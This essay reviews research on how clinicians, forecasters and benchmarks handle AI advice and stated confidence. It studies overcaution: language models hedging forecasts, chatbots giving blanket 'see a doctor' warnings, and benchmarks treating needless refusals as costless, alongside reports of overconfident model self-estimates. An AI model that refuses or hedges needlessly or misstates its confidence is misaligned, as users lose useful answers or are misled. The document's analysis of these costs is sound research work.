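In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists to judge 24 photographs of skin lesions. The dermatologists marked each lesion on a scale from definitely benign (0) to definitely malignant (100), saw an AI's mark on the same scale, and could then move their own. They knew the AI was about 80% accurate. In the 1,384 cases where the dermatologist was wrong at first and the AI was right, the dermatologist switched to the right answer 139 times (10%). Dermatologists who were right at first kept their answer in 487 of the 569 cases (86%) where the AI was wrong.

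The other study concerns Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025) had 22 endoscopists judge videos with and without an AI that laid a heat map over suspicious tissue. They report that examiners disregarded correct AI advice in 16% of cases, which is a share of all 1,034 decisions, including those where the AI was wrong. Of the 880 decisions where the AI was right, examiners got 165 wrong, or 19%. Without the AI, examiners had been wrong in 240 of those 880 cases, and they corrected 86 of them with its advice.

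The published counts allow a direct comparison.

| | Dermatologists | Endoscopists |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong without AI, corrected by right advice | 10% | 36% |
| Right without AI, spoiled by wrong advice | 14% | 29% |
| Accuracy without AI | 64% | 69% |
| Accuracy with AI | 65% | 74% |
| The AI's own accuracy | 79% | 85% |

Both groups would have done better by copying the AI, the dermatologists by about 14 points and the endoscopists by about 11. (Roser and colleagues put the gain from blind trust at around 16 points, but that leaves out 55 decisions that examiners got right although the AI was wrong.)

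The 10% figure understates how much the AI's advice influenced the dermatologists. Küper and colleagues counted an answer as right only if it was above 60 for a malignant lesion or no higher than 40 for a benign one, so a dermatologist who moved from 45 to 60 on a malignant lesion counted as wrong both times. Still, the dermatologists moved on average only about a tenth of the way towards the AI's mark, whereas people in advice experiments typically move about three tenths.

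Underconfidence can't explain why the dermatologists discounted the AI's advice, because the AI was calibrated. Its mark was always 15 to 25 points from one end of the scale, so it stated 75% to 85% confidence, and it was right 79% of the time. But its confidence couldn't help the dermatologists tell which answers to trust, because the researchers chose at random which lesions the AI would get wrong and where in that narrow range its mark would fall.

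The endoscopists' AI gave no percentages, but its heat map was sometimes steady and sometimes flickered. The map was steady in 82% of the cases where an examiner changed a wrong answer to a right one, but in only 37.5% of those where an examiner changed a right answer to a wrong one. Flickering may have unintentionally signaled uncertainty. It may also have been more common on difficult lesions, where examiners had other reasons to hesitate. When the researchers asked examiners why they had ignored the AI, many could say only that it "did not feel right".

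### Two mistakes in reading the same X-ray

A much larger experiment helps explain why good advice can fail to improve decisions. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither alongside each X-ray. Both the AI and the radiologists gave their answers as probabilities, such as a 30% chance of a cloudy area in the lung.

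The researchers used three designs to separate the effect of the AI from differences between radiologists and patients. In the first, each radiologist worked under all four conditions but with different patients in each. In the second, radiologists assessed the same patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings to help them forget the earlier ones. In the third, they assessed each patient first without the AI and then with it. The researchers judged every answer against the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, since many of the medical conditions being assessed have no definitive test.

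The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its predictions, their estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's but, on average, no closer to the specialists' verdict. Access to clinical history, which the AI was not given, moved their estimates 4% closer to that verdict.

The average conceals two opposite effects. Radiologists improved when the AI was nearly sure that a finding was absent, and got worse when its probability was in the middle of the scale. Likewise, the AI helped radiologists who were unsure on their own and harmed those who were already confident that nothing was there. Nobody who combined evidence correctly would do worse, on average, for having more of it. Agarwal and colleagues therefore fitted a model of how the radiologists combined the AI's evidence with their own:

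$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b\left[\log\frac{a}{1-a} - \log\frac{r}{1-r}\right] + d\,\log\frac{h}{1-h}$$

Here $h$ is the radiologist's own probability, $a$ is the probability that the AI's prediction implies, $r$ is how common the finding is, and $p$ is the radiologist's final estimate. The term in square brackets is the AI's evidence, or how far its prediction raises or lowers the odds from their usual level. If the two sources of evidence were independent, $b$ and $d$ should both be 1. The estimated values were 0.26 for the AI and 0.88 for the radiologist's own reading.

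Automation neglect means giving the AI too little weight relative to one's own reading. In the earlier example of a finding that 10% of patients have, the doctor's 20% and the AI's 30% combined to 49%. A radiologist using the estimated weights would reach only about 30%.

A radiologist who made only this mistake would waste some of the AI's evidence but would never do worse for having it. The harm comes from a second mistake, the correlation neglect that Amin and colleagues model. The radiologist and the AI have looked at the same X-ray, so much of the AI's evidence is already in the radiologist's own estimate. In the model that best fits the data, radiologists ignore this overlap.

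Ignoring the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own can even send radiologists in the wrong direction. Suppose the radiologist thinks the same finding is 50% likely and the AI says 30%. Since 30% is well above the usual 10%, she treats it as further evidence for the finding and raises her estimate to 59%. But if the AI has already taken account of everything she saw, she should lower it to 30%. The real radiologists behaved much like this. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, they raised their estimates on average, although combining the evidence correctly would have lowered them.

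Giving the AI too little weight limits the damage from ignoring the overlap. If she gave it full weight and still ignored the overlap, she would go up to 79%. Persuading radiologists to trust the AI more, or making it sound more confident, could therefore backfire unless they also learned how much of its evidence they already had. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, as things stand, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction.

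The results suggest that underconfidence could hurt if, for example, an AI said 30% when it should have said 5%, because that would move its prediction from the range that helped radiologists into the range that harmed them. But the experiment varied only whether radiologists saw the AI's probability, not the probability itself. X-rays that get a middling probability are probably harder to read, so radiologists might respond differently to a falsely cautious figure on an easy X-ray.

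### What the newer analyses add

In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) reanalysed the same data to see which radiologists benefited. He scored answers as right or wrong on all 15 findings for which the AI gave predictions, whereas the original analysis concentrated on two. Average accuracy was 90.1% without the AI and 90.6% with it.

Less accurate radiologists gained more, as expected given that they had more errors to correct. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence more closely matched their accuracy also gained more. Radiologists whose match was one standard deviation closer improved by about half a point more. The association is fragile, because it was no longer statistically significant when Martin measured the match with the expected calibration error. It is plausible, though, because an accurate label on the AI is of limited use to a doctor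 who misjudges her own chance of being right.

A second 2026 study casts doubt on the formula, though not on automation neglect. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) asked 377 people in the US to estimate the chance that a person in a photograph was over 21. An AI then told them which side of 21 was more likely, without giving a percentage. People changed their estimates most when the AI contradicted a view they held strongly, and less when they were undecided. Fixed weights on log-odds predict the reverse, and two other models of belief fitted the data better. The participants were lay people who saw only a recommendation, so their behaviour may differ from that of radiologists who see probabilities. But the weight of 0.26 may be only an average over situations in which people respond differently.

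### Pulmonary embolism in routine care

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) examines how doctors treat AI advice when a patient is waiting, which experiments with past cases can't show. It follows a hospital system that introduced an AI to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs, and covers 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists. The AI moved suspicious scans to the top of the queue with an orange alert and marked the rest in grey.

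Radiologists agreed with 84% of the AI's positive results and 97% of its negative ones. They rejected 30% of the positives in the first year and 12% by the second, after which the rate levelled off. Even if the early rejections were mostly under-reliance, much of it was temporary. Radiologists may have learned that the alerts were usually right, just as participants in Li and Steyvers's study learned to interpret an underconfident AI. They may also have started checking less carefully. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues can't distinguish between these explanations, and the software's interface also improved over the period.

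A rejected alert may be a false alarm. In pooled results that the researchers cite, AI systems of this kind detect about 88% of clots and wrongly flag about 14% of scans without one. If 15% of patients had a clot, nearly half of such a system's alerts would be false, and radiologists who rejected only 16% of them would be accepting too many. This hospital's system may well have been more accurate, but agreement rates alone don't show whether radiologists trusted it too little or too much. Death rates were roughly unchanged after the hospital began using the AI.

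The alert looked the same whether the AI was barely over its cut-off or almost certain, so its stated confidence can't explain the rejections, or why some radiologists rejected half of the alerts while others accepted nearly all. Radiologists who hovered the cursor over about 26% of the AI's alerts agreed with its positives 91% of the time. Agreement was 81% both for those who hovered over about 8% and for those who hovered over about 45%. Some apparently ignored the AI, while others examined its results closely and disagreed.

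### When the AI shows how sure it is

Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each and found only two that tested the effect of telling clinicians how certain the AI was. In one, the information improved diagnoses overall, but clinicians did worse when the stated certainty was high. In the other, explanations helped experts handle low-certainty advice but didn't help non-experts.

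A smaller experiment gives the most direct evidence on low confidence. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, recruited 28 US clinicians, most of them radiologists, to classify ultrasound images of the breast as healthy, benign or malignant. The AI was right about 81% of the time. The clinicians worked through five stages of ten images each:

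1. They diagnosed the images alone.
2. They saw the AI's diagnosis.
3. They also saw its probability for each of the three diagnoses.
4. The AI also marked where it thought the tumour was.
5. The AI also showed which parts of the marked area it was more and less sure about.

From the second stage on, clinicians rated how much they trusted and agreed with the AI, and gave their own diagnosis if they disagreed. When the AI's confidence was low, they trusted it less, agreed with it less and took longer. When its confidence was high, they trusted it more but relied on it too much, and their diagnoses became less accurate.

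So low confidence makes clinicians hold back, which is how underconfidence would lead them to leave good advice unused. But agreeing less with the AI is a loss only when the AI is right. The AI's confidence also seems to have varied with the image, so clinicians may have slowed down because the image was hard rather than because the AI's confidence was low. And since everyone completed the stages in the same order, practice and fatigue could explain some of the differences between stages.

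*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* found a much weaker response when clinicians could see whether an AI was confident or uncertain about each image. Their average confidence in their own diagnosis was 7.82 when the AI was confident and 7.69 when it was uncertain. Before they could see the AI's certainty, the averages for the same two kinds of prediction were 7.54 and 7.47, so showing it widened the gap by only about 0.06. These figures measure how sure the clinicians felt, and their diagnoses could have changed by more or by less.

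*Engaging with AI* (2025), a study of high-stakes decisions, found that people who saw the AI's confidence followed its advice more when it was right and less when it was wrong. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, 53 of which dealt with explanations or displays of uncertainty. Of those, 38 reported that such features made the AI easier to interpret or improved diagnoses. But 22 found that the format mattered, with some formats adding mental effort or leading users to infer more certainty than the AI had.

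To isolate the effect of underconfidence, researchers would need to give clinicians the same correct advice with different stated confidence, as Li and colleagues did with lay people and photographs of cities. In that study, understating the AI's confidence by ten points cut the rate at which people switched to its answer by 29%. As a rough guess, if the endoscopists had reacted in the same way, the AI would have corrected about 25 fewer wrong answers in 1,034 decisions and turned about 6 fewer right answers wrong, so their accuracy would have fallen by almost two points. Their accuracy was already about 11 points below the AI's own, even though the AI stated no confidence. On this guess, underconfidence would add to the good advice that goes unused in medicine, but most of that advice goes unused for other reasons.

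### Clinicians who accept wrong advice

Other clinicians accept wrong advice more often than they reject correct advice. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports a pilot study with 59 nurses and 9 physicians. Each participant read 21 short descriptions of fictional patients, each with a diagnosis and recommendation from an AI, and accepted or rejected the recommendation. Participants accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of 680 correct ones (16%). They accepted the wrong ones even though they reported trusting them less and learned after every case whether the AI had been right.

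The AI in this pilot was wrong in 11 of the 21 cases, which gave participants many chances to accept a bad answer. If clinicians erred at the pilot's rates with an AI that was right 85% of the time, then out of every 100 recommendations they would reject about 14 correct ones and accept about 7 or 8 wrong ones. The two mistakes would be equally common if the AI were right about 75% of the time. Clinicians would probably behave differently with a better AI, and one accepted error could do more harm than several rejected corrections. But their accepting half of the wrong advice in the pilot doesn't by itself show that over-reliance is the bigger problem in practice.

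Wrong advice can mislead specialists too. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with advice, which was wrong in two of the eight cases. Among the radiologists, 28% got both of those cases wrong and 28% got both right. Among the other physicians, 42% got both wrong and 17% got both right. Wrong advice had an even larger effect in a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, summarised in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026). When the AI's suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

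These results are hard to reconcile with the finding that dermatologists kept 86% of their right answers. The order of events may explain part of the difference. The dermatologists had to give an answer before they saw the AI's mark, whereas the physicians in the experiment by Gaube and colleagues and the nurses in the pilot saw the advice from the start. People who have already given an answer have a reason to defend it, while those who read the advice first may just look for signs that it is right.

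Less specialised staff also have more to gain from correct AI advice. Specialists can spot more of the AI's errors, and should give its advice less weight because their own judgement is better, but this also leads them to reject more of its correct advice. In the Barrett's study, the AI's correct advice fixed 38% of the non-experts' wrong answers but only 28% of the experts'. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* likewise reports considerable gains for physicians who weren't specialists in the task when the AI was right and marked its findings on the image.

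This pattern doesn't always hold. Jackson and colleagues found nine studies in which AI helped experts and non-experts about equally, six in which it helped non-experts more and two in which it helped experts more. The dermatologists with more experience relied less on the AI, but those with more than five years' experience gained as much accuracy as the rest. Strong and colleagues consider it an open hypothesis that less experienced clinicians gain more from AI and are also more likely to accept its errors.

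If that hypothesis is right, misstated confidence would affect the two groups differently. Specialists already discount good advice, so an understated figure would give them one more reason to ignore it. An overstated figure would be more dangerous for inexperienced staff. Reporting the accurate probability to both groups avoids guessing who is reading, though it won't by itself correct how much weight they give it.

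Clinicians' opinions of an AI don't reliably predict how they use it. In the experiment by Gaube and colleagues, human experts wrote all the advice. Radiologists rated it lower when it was labeled as coming from an AI, but they followed it just as often. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found that clinicians trusted an AI's advice less than a familiar scoring rule, yet agreed with the AI more. The drop in trust that Rezaeian and colleagues found at low confidence therefore doesn't necessarily mean an equal drop in use.

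Experience doesn't reliably correct these habits either. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when the AI was right and 40% when it was wrong, but their confidence didn't vary with whether the AI was right.

### Patients and routine cautions

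Patients are often deciding whether to see a doctor at all, and the hedge is often a routine line advising them to do so. Evidence about clinicians doesn't easily apply to patients, who have less knowledge to check an answer against and bear the consequences themselves. Kim and colleagues asked lay people medical questions, but these tested knowledge of facts rather than decisions about seeking care.

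Even for clinicians, the evidence on referral and testing decisions is of very low certainty, according to the systematic review *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*. The review includes the strep throat experiment, in which clinicians who agreed more with the AI also ordered more tests. The AI's recommendations in that experiment were always correct, so the result provides little evidence about needless testing.

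Some of the effect of routine caution can be calculated. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot about their symptoms and 50 of them need urgent care. If the chatbot advises everyone to see a doctor and 40% comply, 380 people go needlessly and 30 of the 50 who need urgent care stay at home. Suppose instead that it gives this advice only to 45 of the urgent cases and 95 of the others. If 40% again comply, 38 people go needlessly and 32 who need urgent care stay at home. The second approach avoids 90% of the needless visits but misses two more urgent cases.

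The second would miss fewer cases than the first if people took a rarer warning more seriously. If 80% followed it, 76 people would seek care needlessly and 14 people who urgently needed it would stay at home. Studies of health chatbots could test this by recording what people do after a warning and whether they needed care, as well as whether the chatbot's answer was correct.

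## Forecasting records and the correction of timid probabilities

People who forecast elections, wars and prices leave a record that is easier to check than that of most doctors or chatbots, because each forecast is a probability and the outcome eventually becomes known. Researchers can move every probability in a set of old forecasts further from 50% and recalculate the Brier score. If the score improves, the forecasts were too timid, and the size of the improvement shows how much accuracy was lost.

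By this test, averages of several forecasts are often underconfident. Results for single forecasters are more mixed, and most of the 2026 tests of AI models have found overconfidence.

### Why averages are too timid

Individual people tend to err slightly towards overconfidence. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, studied 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 people made over three years of a US government tournament. The forecasters were about 3% overconfident on average, and more so when they were most sure. An hour of training halved overconfidence over the following year, and training combined with teamwork brought it down to 1%.

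Yet Ranjan and Gneiting showed in 2010 that the average of several calibrated forecasts is underconfident. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) helps explain why with an example. Someone picks a coin at random from a basket holding a fair coin and a two-headed one, then flips it twice. Two forecasters each see a different flip. A forecaster who sees heads should give a 2/3 chance that the coin is two-headed. If both see heads, their average is also 2/3, but anyone who had seen both flips would say 4/5. Each forecaster says 2/3 because they have seen only one flip, and averaging doesn't raise that probability even though together they have seen both.

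Working through the other possible flips shows that the average is also too close to 50% when the forecasters disagree.

| Flips | How often | Average forecast | Accurate probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads | 62.5% | 67% | 80% |
| One head, one tail | 25% | 33% | 0% |
| Two tails | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |

Over many rounds, the average forecast gets a Brier score of 0.1389, while someone who saw both flips would get 0.1000.

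*A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) proves that the underconfidence of such an average is exactly twice the forecasters' disagreement, defined as the average squared distance of their forecasts from the mean. A forecaster who says $p$ should expect a Brier score of $p(1-p)$, so the averages in the table imply a score of 0.1944. The actual score is better by 0.0556, which is twice the disagreement of 0.0278.

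If both forecasters had watched the same flip, though, the average of 2/3 would have been right. How much to correct an average therefore depends on how much evidence the forecasters share, and two identical forecasts of 2/3 don't show that.

Noise also makes averages timid, as Baron and colleagues (2014) point out in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*. Probabilities stop at 0 and 100%, so someone who ought to say 95% can err upwards by only five points but downwards by many more. Suppose one forecaster overstates the correct odds of 19 to 1 fourfold and says 98.7%, while another understates them fourfold and says 82.6%. Their average is 91%. (Averaging the log-odds would give 95% here. With the coins, it would correct the forecast for one head and one tail to 0%, but two heads would still get 67%.)

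Overconfidence in the individual forecasts can cancel out both effects. According to *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, the calibration of an average depends on how many forecasts go into it, how overconfident they are and how much they disagree. If the individual forecasts are overconfident enough, their average will be too.

### Extremising

Extremising moves a probability away from 50% by a formula, to correct underconfidence. The usual formula multiplies the log-odds by a number $d$ greater than 1:

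$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = d\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $p$ is the original probability and $p'$ the corrected one. Neyman and Roughgarden (2022) proposed setting $d$ to √3, or about 1.73. A forecast of 70% has odds of 2.33 to 1. Multiplying the log-odds by √3 raises the odds to 4.34 to 1, or a probability of 81%. The Brier score then improves from 0.09 to 0.035 if the event happens, but worsens from 0.49 to 0.66 if it doesn't.

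The loss in the second case is about three times the gain in the first, so the correction helps only if events forecast at 70% happen more than about 76% of the time. That threshold is halfway between 70% and 81%, because the probability closer to the true one gets the better Brier score on average.

| Original | Corrected with *d* = √3 | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it doesn't | Helps if such events happen more than |
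|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 67% | 0.160 → 0.110 | 0.360 → 0.447 | 63% of the time |
| 70% | 81% | 0.090 → 0.035 | 0.490 → 0.660 | 76% |
| 80% | 92% | 0.040 → 0.007 | 0.640 → 0.841 | 86% |
| 90% | 98% | 0.010 → 0.0005 | 0.810 → 0.957 | 94% |

Forecasts below 50% move towards zero in the same way, so 30% becomes 19%.

Platt scaling is a more flexible version that learns its two numbers, $a$ and $b$, from past forecasts and outcomes:

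$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a\,\log\frac{p}{1-p} + b$$

The forecasts spread out if $a$ is above 1 and contract if it is below 1. The other number, $b$, shifts every forecast up or down, which helps correct a forecaster who leans too far towards yes. Vodrahalli and colleagues used the same formula to exaggerate an AI's confidence for human readers, but the aim here is to make the probabilities accurate. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) describes another fitted correction for averaged forecasts, which uses the beta distribution and also has two adjustable numbers.

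Rescaling can't supply evidence that a forecaster lacks. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) compared forecasts from individually rescaled language models with combined forecasts from pairs of models. The best rescaled model matched or beat the best pair in only 2 of 16 comparisons.

### The AIA Forecaster

The best-known case of timid AI forecasts comes from the investment firm Bridgewater. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that runs OpenAI's o3 language model ten times on each question. Each run searches the news independently and produces a probability. The researchers tested the system on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark.

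A single run had a Brier score of 0.1182, the average of ten runs scored 0.1140, and that average scored 0.1076 after correction with $d$ = √3. The correction improved the score by 0.0064, more than averaging did. For users whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, average loss is half the excess Brier score, so they would lose about 0.003 more per decision without the correction.

That may overstate what the correction did. Alur and colleagues also give 0.1076 as the score of their complete system, in which a supervising model looks into disagreements between the runs. With the supervisor but no correction, the system scored 0.1125, so the correction may have lowered the score by only 0.0049.

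The correction improved forecasts of 60% to 80% the most, followed by those of 20% to 40%. It hardly changes forecasts near 50%, and confident forecasts that are right have little room to improve. Forecasts on the wrong side of 50% got worse because the formula pushes them further from the truth.

The researchers didn't fit $d$ to their own questions, to avoid tailoring it to one benchmark. Platt scaling fitted to other questions in the same set would have scored 0.1071, only slightly better. When they fitted Platt scaling to a different collection of questions, it scored 0.1104 and kept just over half the benefit.

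Alur and colleagues conclude that language models hedge too much, and suspect that training on human feedback is the cause. Changing the prompt did little to stop it. In one example, the model put the chance of a swimming record that had stood for 14 years surviving any given week above 99%, but lowered its forecast from 98% to 97% to allow for unknown risks. The record stood, and the lower forecast scored only slightly worse.

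Another example is less convincing. The model gave a 60% chance that an index of US corporate bonds would rise within a month, and it did. But the model estimated that the index had risen in about 61% of comparable months, so 60% was a sensible forecast. Extremising would have raised it to 67%. The benchmark results also come from averages of ten runs, so they don't show how much of the timidity was in each run and how much came from averaging.

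Superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record, answered the same questions, and their median forecast, from about eight people per question, scored 0.1110. The AI's average was slightly worse before correction and slightly better afterwards, although the final difference wasn't statistically significant. A fair comparison requires correcting the superforecasters' medians too. This improved their score, but the corrected AI still did better. The best value of $d$ was 1.72 for the superforecasters, almost exactly √3, and 2.27 for the AI.

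### Newer tests often find overconfidence

Extremising makes an already overconfident forecaster worse. Suppose an AI says 70% for events that happen 60% of the time. The error adds 0.01 to its expected Brier score, or 0.045 if the forecast is extremised to 81%.

Several 2026 studies found overconfidence in models' forecasts. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) collected forecasts from Claude Sonnet 4 and several open-weight models on 1,614 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site, and Polymarket, where people bet on events, and found that the models' stated probabilities were overconfident. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4, and found them overconfident on yes-or-no questions about science. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*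 (2026), a survey, also reports overconfidence on prediction markets, and worse calibration in models that reason at length before answering.

In *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) averaged the forecasts of a panel of AI agents on 250 Polymarket questions and found that even these averages were overconfident when they leaned towards yes. Their correction pulls every forecast towards 30%, roughly the share of those questions that resolved yes, and pulls harder on forecasts above that figure. It lowers a forecast of 70% to 50%, whereas the AIA Forecaster's correction would raise it to 81%.

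Models can be even further off about their own abilities. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its chance of resolving each of 87 open mathematical conjectures. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it resolved only nine, or 10%. Extremising would hardly have changed the 42 estimates in the fifties, though the model resolved only about 5% of those conjectures. Platt scaling with a negative $b$ could have lowered all the estimates. The model did tend to give higher estimates to the conjectures it could resolve, so its estimates would still have helped someone decide which to try first.

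Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok forecast all 104 matches. The outcomes to which the models gave the highest probability happened more often than forecast, so all four models looked underconfident. But favourites did unusually well in this tournament. Bookmakers looked underconfident too, as favourites they put at about 62% won 78% of the time. Bolder forecasts would probably have scored better in this World Cup, but this is weak evidence that they would in the next one. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), which averaged football forecasts from seven model versions, found no consistent overconfidence or underconfidence.

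The direction can also vary within one system. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tested a forecasting agent built on Gemini 3.1 Pro and found no clear overall gain from Platt scaling. The system tended to be overconfident on Polymarket questions and underconfident on questions from DBnomics, a database of economic statistics. A single value of $d$ would help with one group and hurt with the other. (For the DBnomics questions the system submitted a statistical estimate instead of the language model's own forecast, so the model may not have been the timid part.)

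Cautious forecasts are not necessarily underconfident. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on 3,000 Polymarket questions without letting them search for news. The four Claude models gave similar, hedged forecasts. On recent questions they scored between 0.183 and 0.192 (lower is better), not much better than the 0.216 from always forecasting the overall share of yes outcomes. When a model has so little information about a question, a forecast near that share is reasonable.

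Developers therefore need to check the direction of the error on recent forecasts by the same model, and on the kind of question its users will ask. Dai and colleagues, for example, fitted Platt scaling to forecasts by the open-weight model Qwen3-32B on Metaculus and Polymarket. The correction reduced the expected calibration error from 0.111 to 0.079 on later questions from those sites, but raised it from 0.097 to 0.148 on questions from Kalshi, another prediction market.

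### What the scores leave out

Forecasting records directly measure the accuracy lost to underconfidence, but they don't show what a person would have done with the uncorrected forecast. Hearing 70% instead of 81% changes the decision only for someone whose threshold for acting lies between the two. A user who had noticed that the AI was underconfident might already be reading its 70% as 81%. If the developer then corrected the forecasts without telling her, she would read the new 81% as 92%.

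A forecast's score also doesn't show how much the forecast adds to what the user already knows. Alur and colleagues tested their AI system on 1,610 harder questions from a prediction market, where it scored 0.126 and the market price scored 0.111 (lower is better). A weighted average of the two, with about a third of the weight on the AI, scored 0.106. A user who ignored the AI because the market was more accurate would have missed that improvement, and one who weighted the two equally would have relied on the AI too much.

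Researchers could measure what users lose to timidity by showing one group an AI's original forecasts and another group the corrected ones, then comparing the groups' decisions.

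## Benchmarks that price wrong answers and needless refusals

Most benchmarks for language models count right answers and ignore stated confidence. A model that is right 85% of the time gets the same score whether it sounds sure of every answer or of none. Most also treat "I don't know" as a wrong answer. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) examines four widely used benchmarks and finds that none gives credit for declining to answer. On a question with four options, a blind guess scores a quarter of a point on average and "I don't know" scores nothing, so a developer who tunes a model for these scores teaches it to guess.

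Some newer benchmarks penalize both wrong answers and needless refusals, so they can show whether a model makes either mistake too often. They still don't measure what users do with the model's answers.

### What calibration error leaves out

Expected calibration error measures the gap between stated confidence and accuracy, but not whether the confidence is too high or too low. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked ten models for their confidence on school mathematics problems. Two small models had nearly the same error, 0.157 for GPT-5-nano and 0.149 for Gemma-3n-E4B. GPT-5-nano's stated confidence averaged 81%, though judging by the published scores it was right about 97% of the time. Gemma's averaged almost 100%, and it was right about 85% of the time.

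A low calibration error doesn't make confidence scores useful. In *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*, Gupta (2026) had GPT-4o-mini sort 1,000 support tickets into eight categories. When the prompt included examples, the model gave 100% confidence every time but was right on 46% of the tickets. Gupta then used other tickets to recalibrate the scores, which changed every 100% to 48% and cut the calibration error from 0.54 to 0.02. Every ticket still had the same score, so users couldn't use the scores to decide which tickets to check.

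Assigning a penalty to each outcome shows how misstated confidence affects decisions. Gupta assumed a penalty of 0 for sending a ticket to the right team, 1 for having a person sort it, and 5 for sending it to the wrong team. If $p$ is the probability of choosing the right team, automatic routing has a lower expected penalty than human sorting when $5(1-p) < 1$, so $p$ must be above 80%.

A simple statistical classifier in the same study was underconfident. The published results imply that when its confidence was 60% to 70%, it was right about 85% of the time. Taking its figures at face value and automatically routing only tickets marked 80% or more would have cost 0.556 per ticket. Gupta used separate tickets to find the best cut-off, which was 60%, and the cost fell to 0.472. Per 1,000 tickets, the 80% cut-off would have added 84 units of cost and sent people 218 more tickets to sort, about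 192 of which the classifier would have routed correctly.

### UtilityBench

*UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang et al., 2026) applies this kind of scoring to 15,000 questions. Half can be answered and come from 17 existing tests in fields such as medicine, law and coding. The other half call for a refusal because they leave out necessary information or rest on a false premise. Asking for clarification counts as a refusal.

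| | Model answers | Model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Question can be answered | +1 if right, −*L* if wrong | −*C* |
| Question calls for refusal | −*L* | +1 |

The penalty for a wrong answer, *L*, varies by question. The penalty for a needless refusal, *C*, is the same for every question and represents the trouble of getting the answer elsewhere. Lei and colleagues normally set *C* to 2.

Suppose a question can be answered and the model's answer has probability $p$ of being right. Answering earns $p - (1-p)L$ on average, and refusing earns $-C$. Answering is at least as good when

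$$(1+L)\,p - L \ge -C, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p \ge \frac{L-C}{1+L}$$

This is the usual threshold for acting, since a wrong answer scores $L - C$ lower than a refusal, and a refusal scores $1 + C$ lower than a right answer.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 9. If a refusal scores 0, a model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure. If a needless refusal loses 2 points, the threshold falls to 70%. A model that is accurately 80% sure would average 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 by answering, so it should refuse under the first rule and answer under the second. If it underestimated its chance of being right as 65%, it would refuse under both rules and, under the second, score one point lower on average than if it had answered.

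The rule assumes that the question can certainly be answered. If the model estimates a 20% chance that the question calls for a refusal, refusing earns 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 2 = −1.4 on average, and the confidence needed to answer rises from 70% to 76%.

#### How Lei and colleagues set the costs

Judging the harm of an error on a numerical scale is difficult, so Lei and colleagues used comparisons. They made 18,750 sets of four questions and asked language models which question in each set would do the most harm if someone relied on a wrong answer, and which the least. At least two models judged each set, with others joining when they disagreed. A statistical model then combined the choices into a single severity score for each question, $\eta_i$, which they converted into a cost:

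$$L_i = 2\,\exp(\eta_i - \text{median}\;\eta)$$

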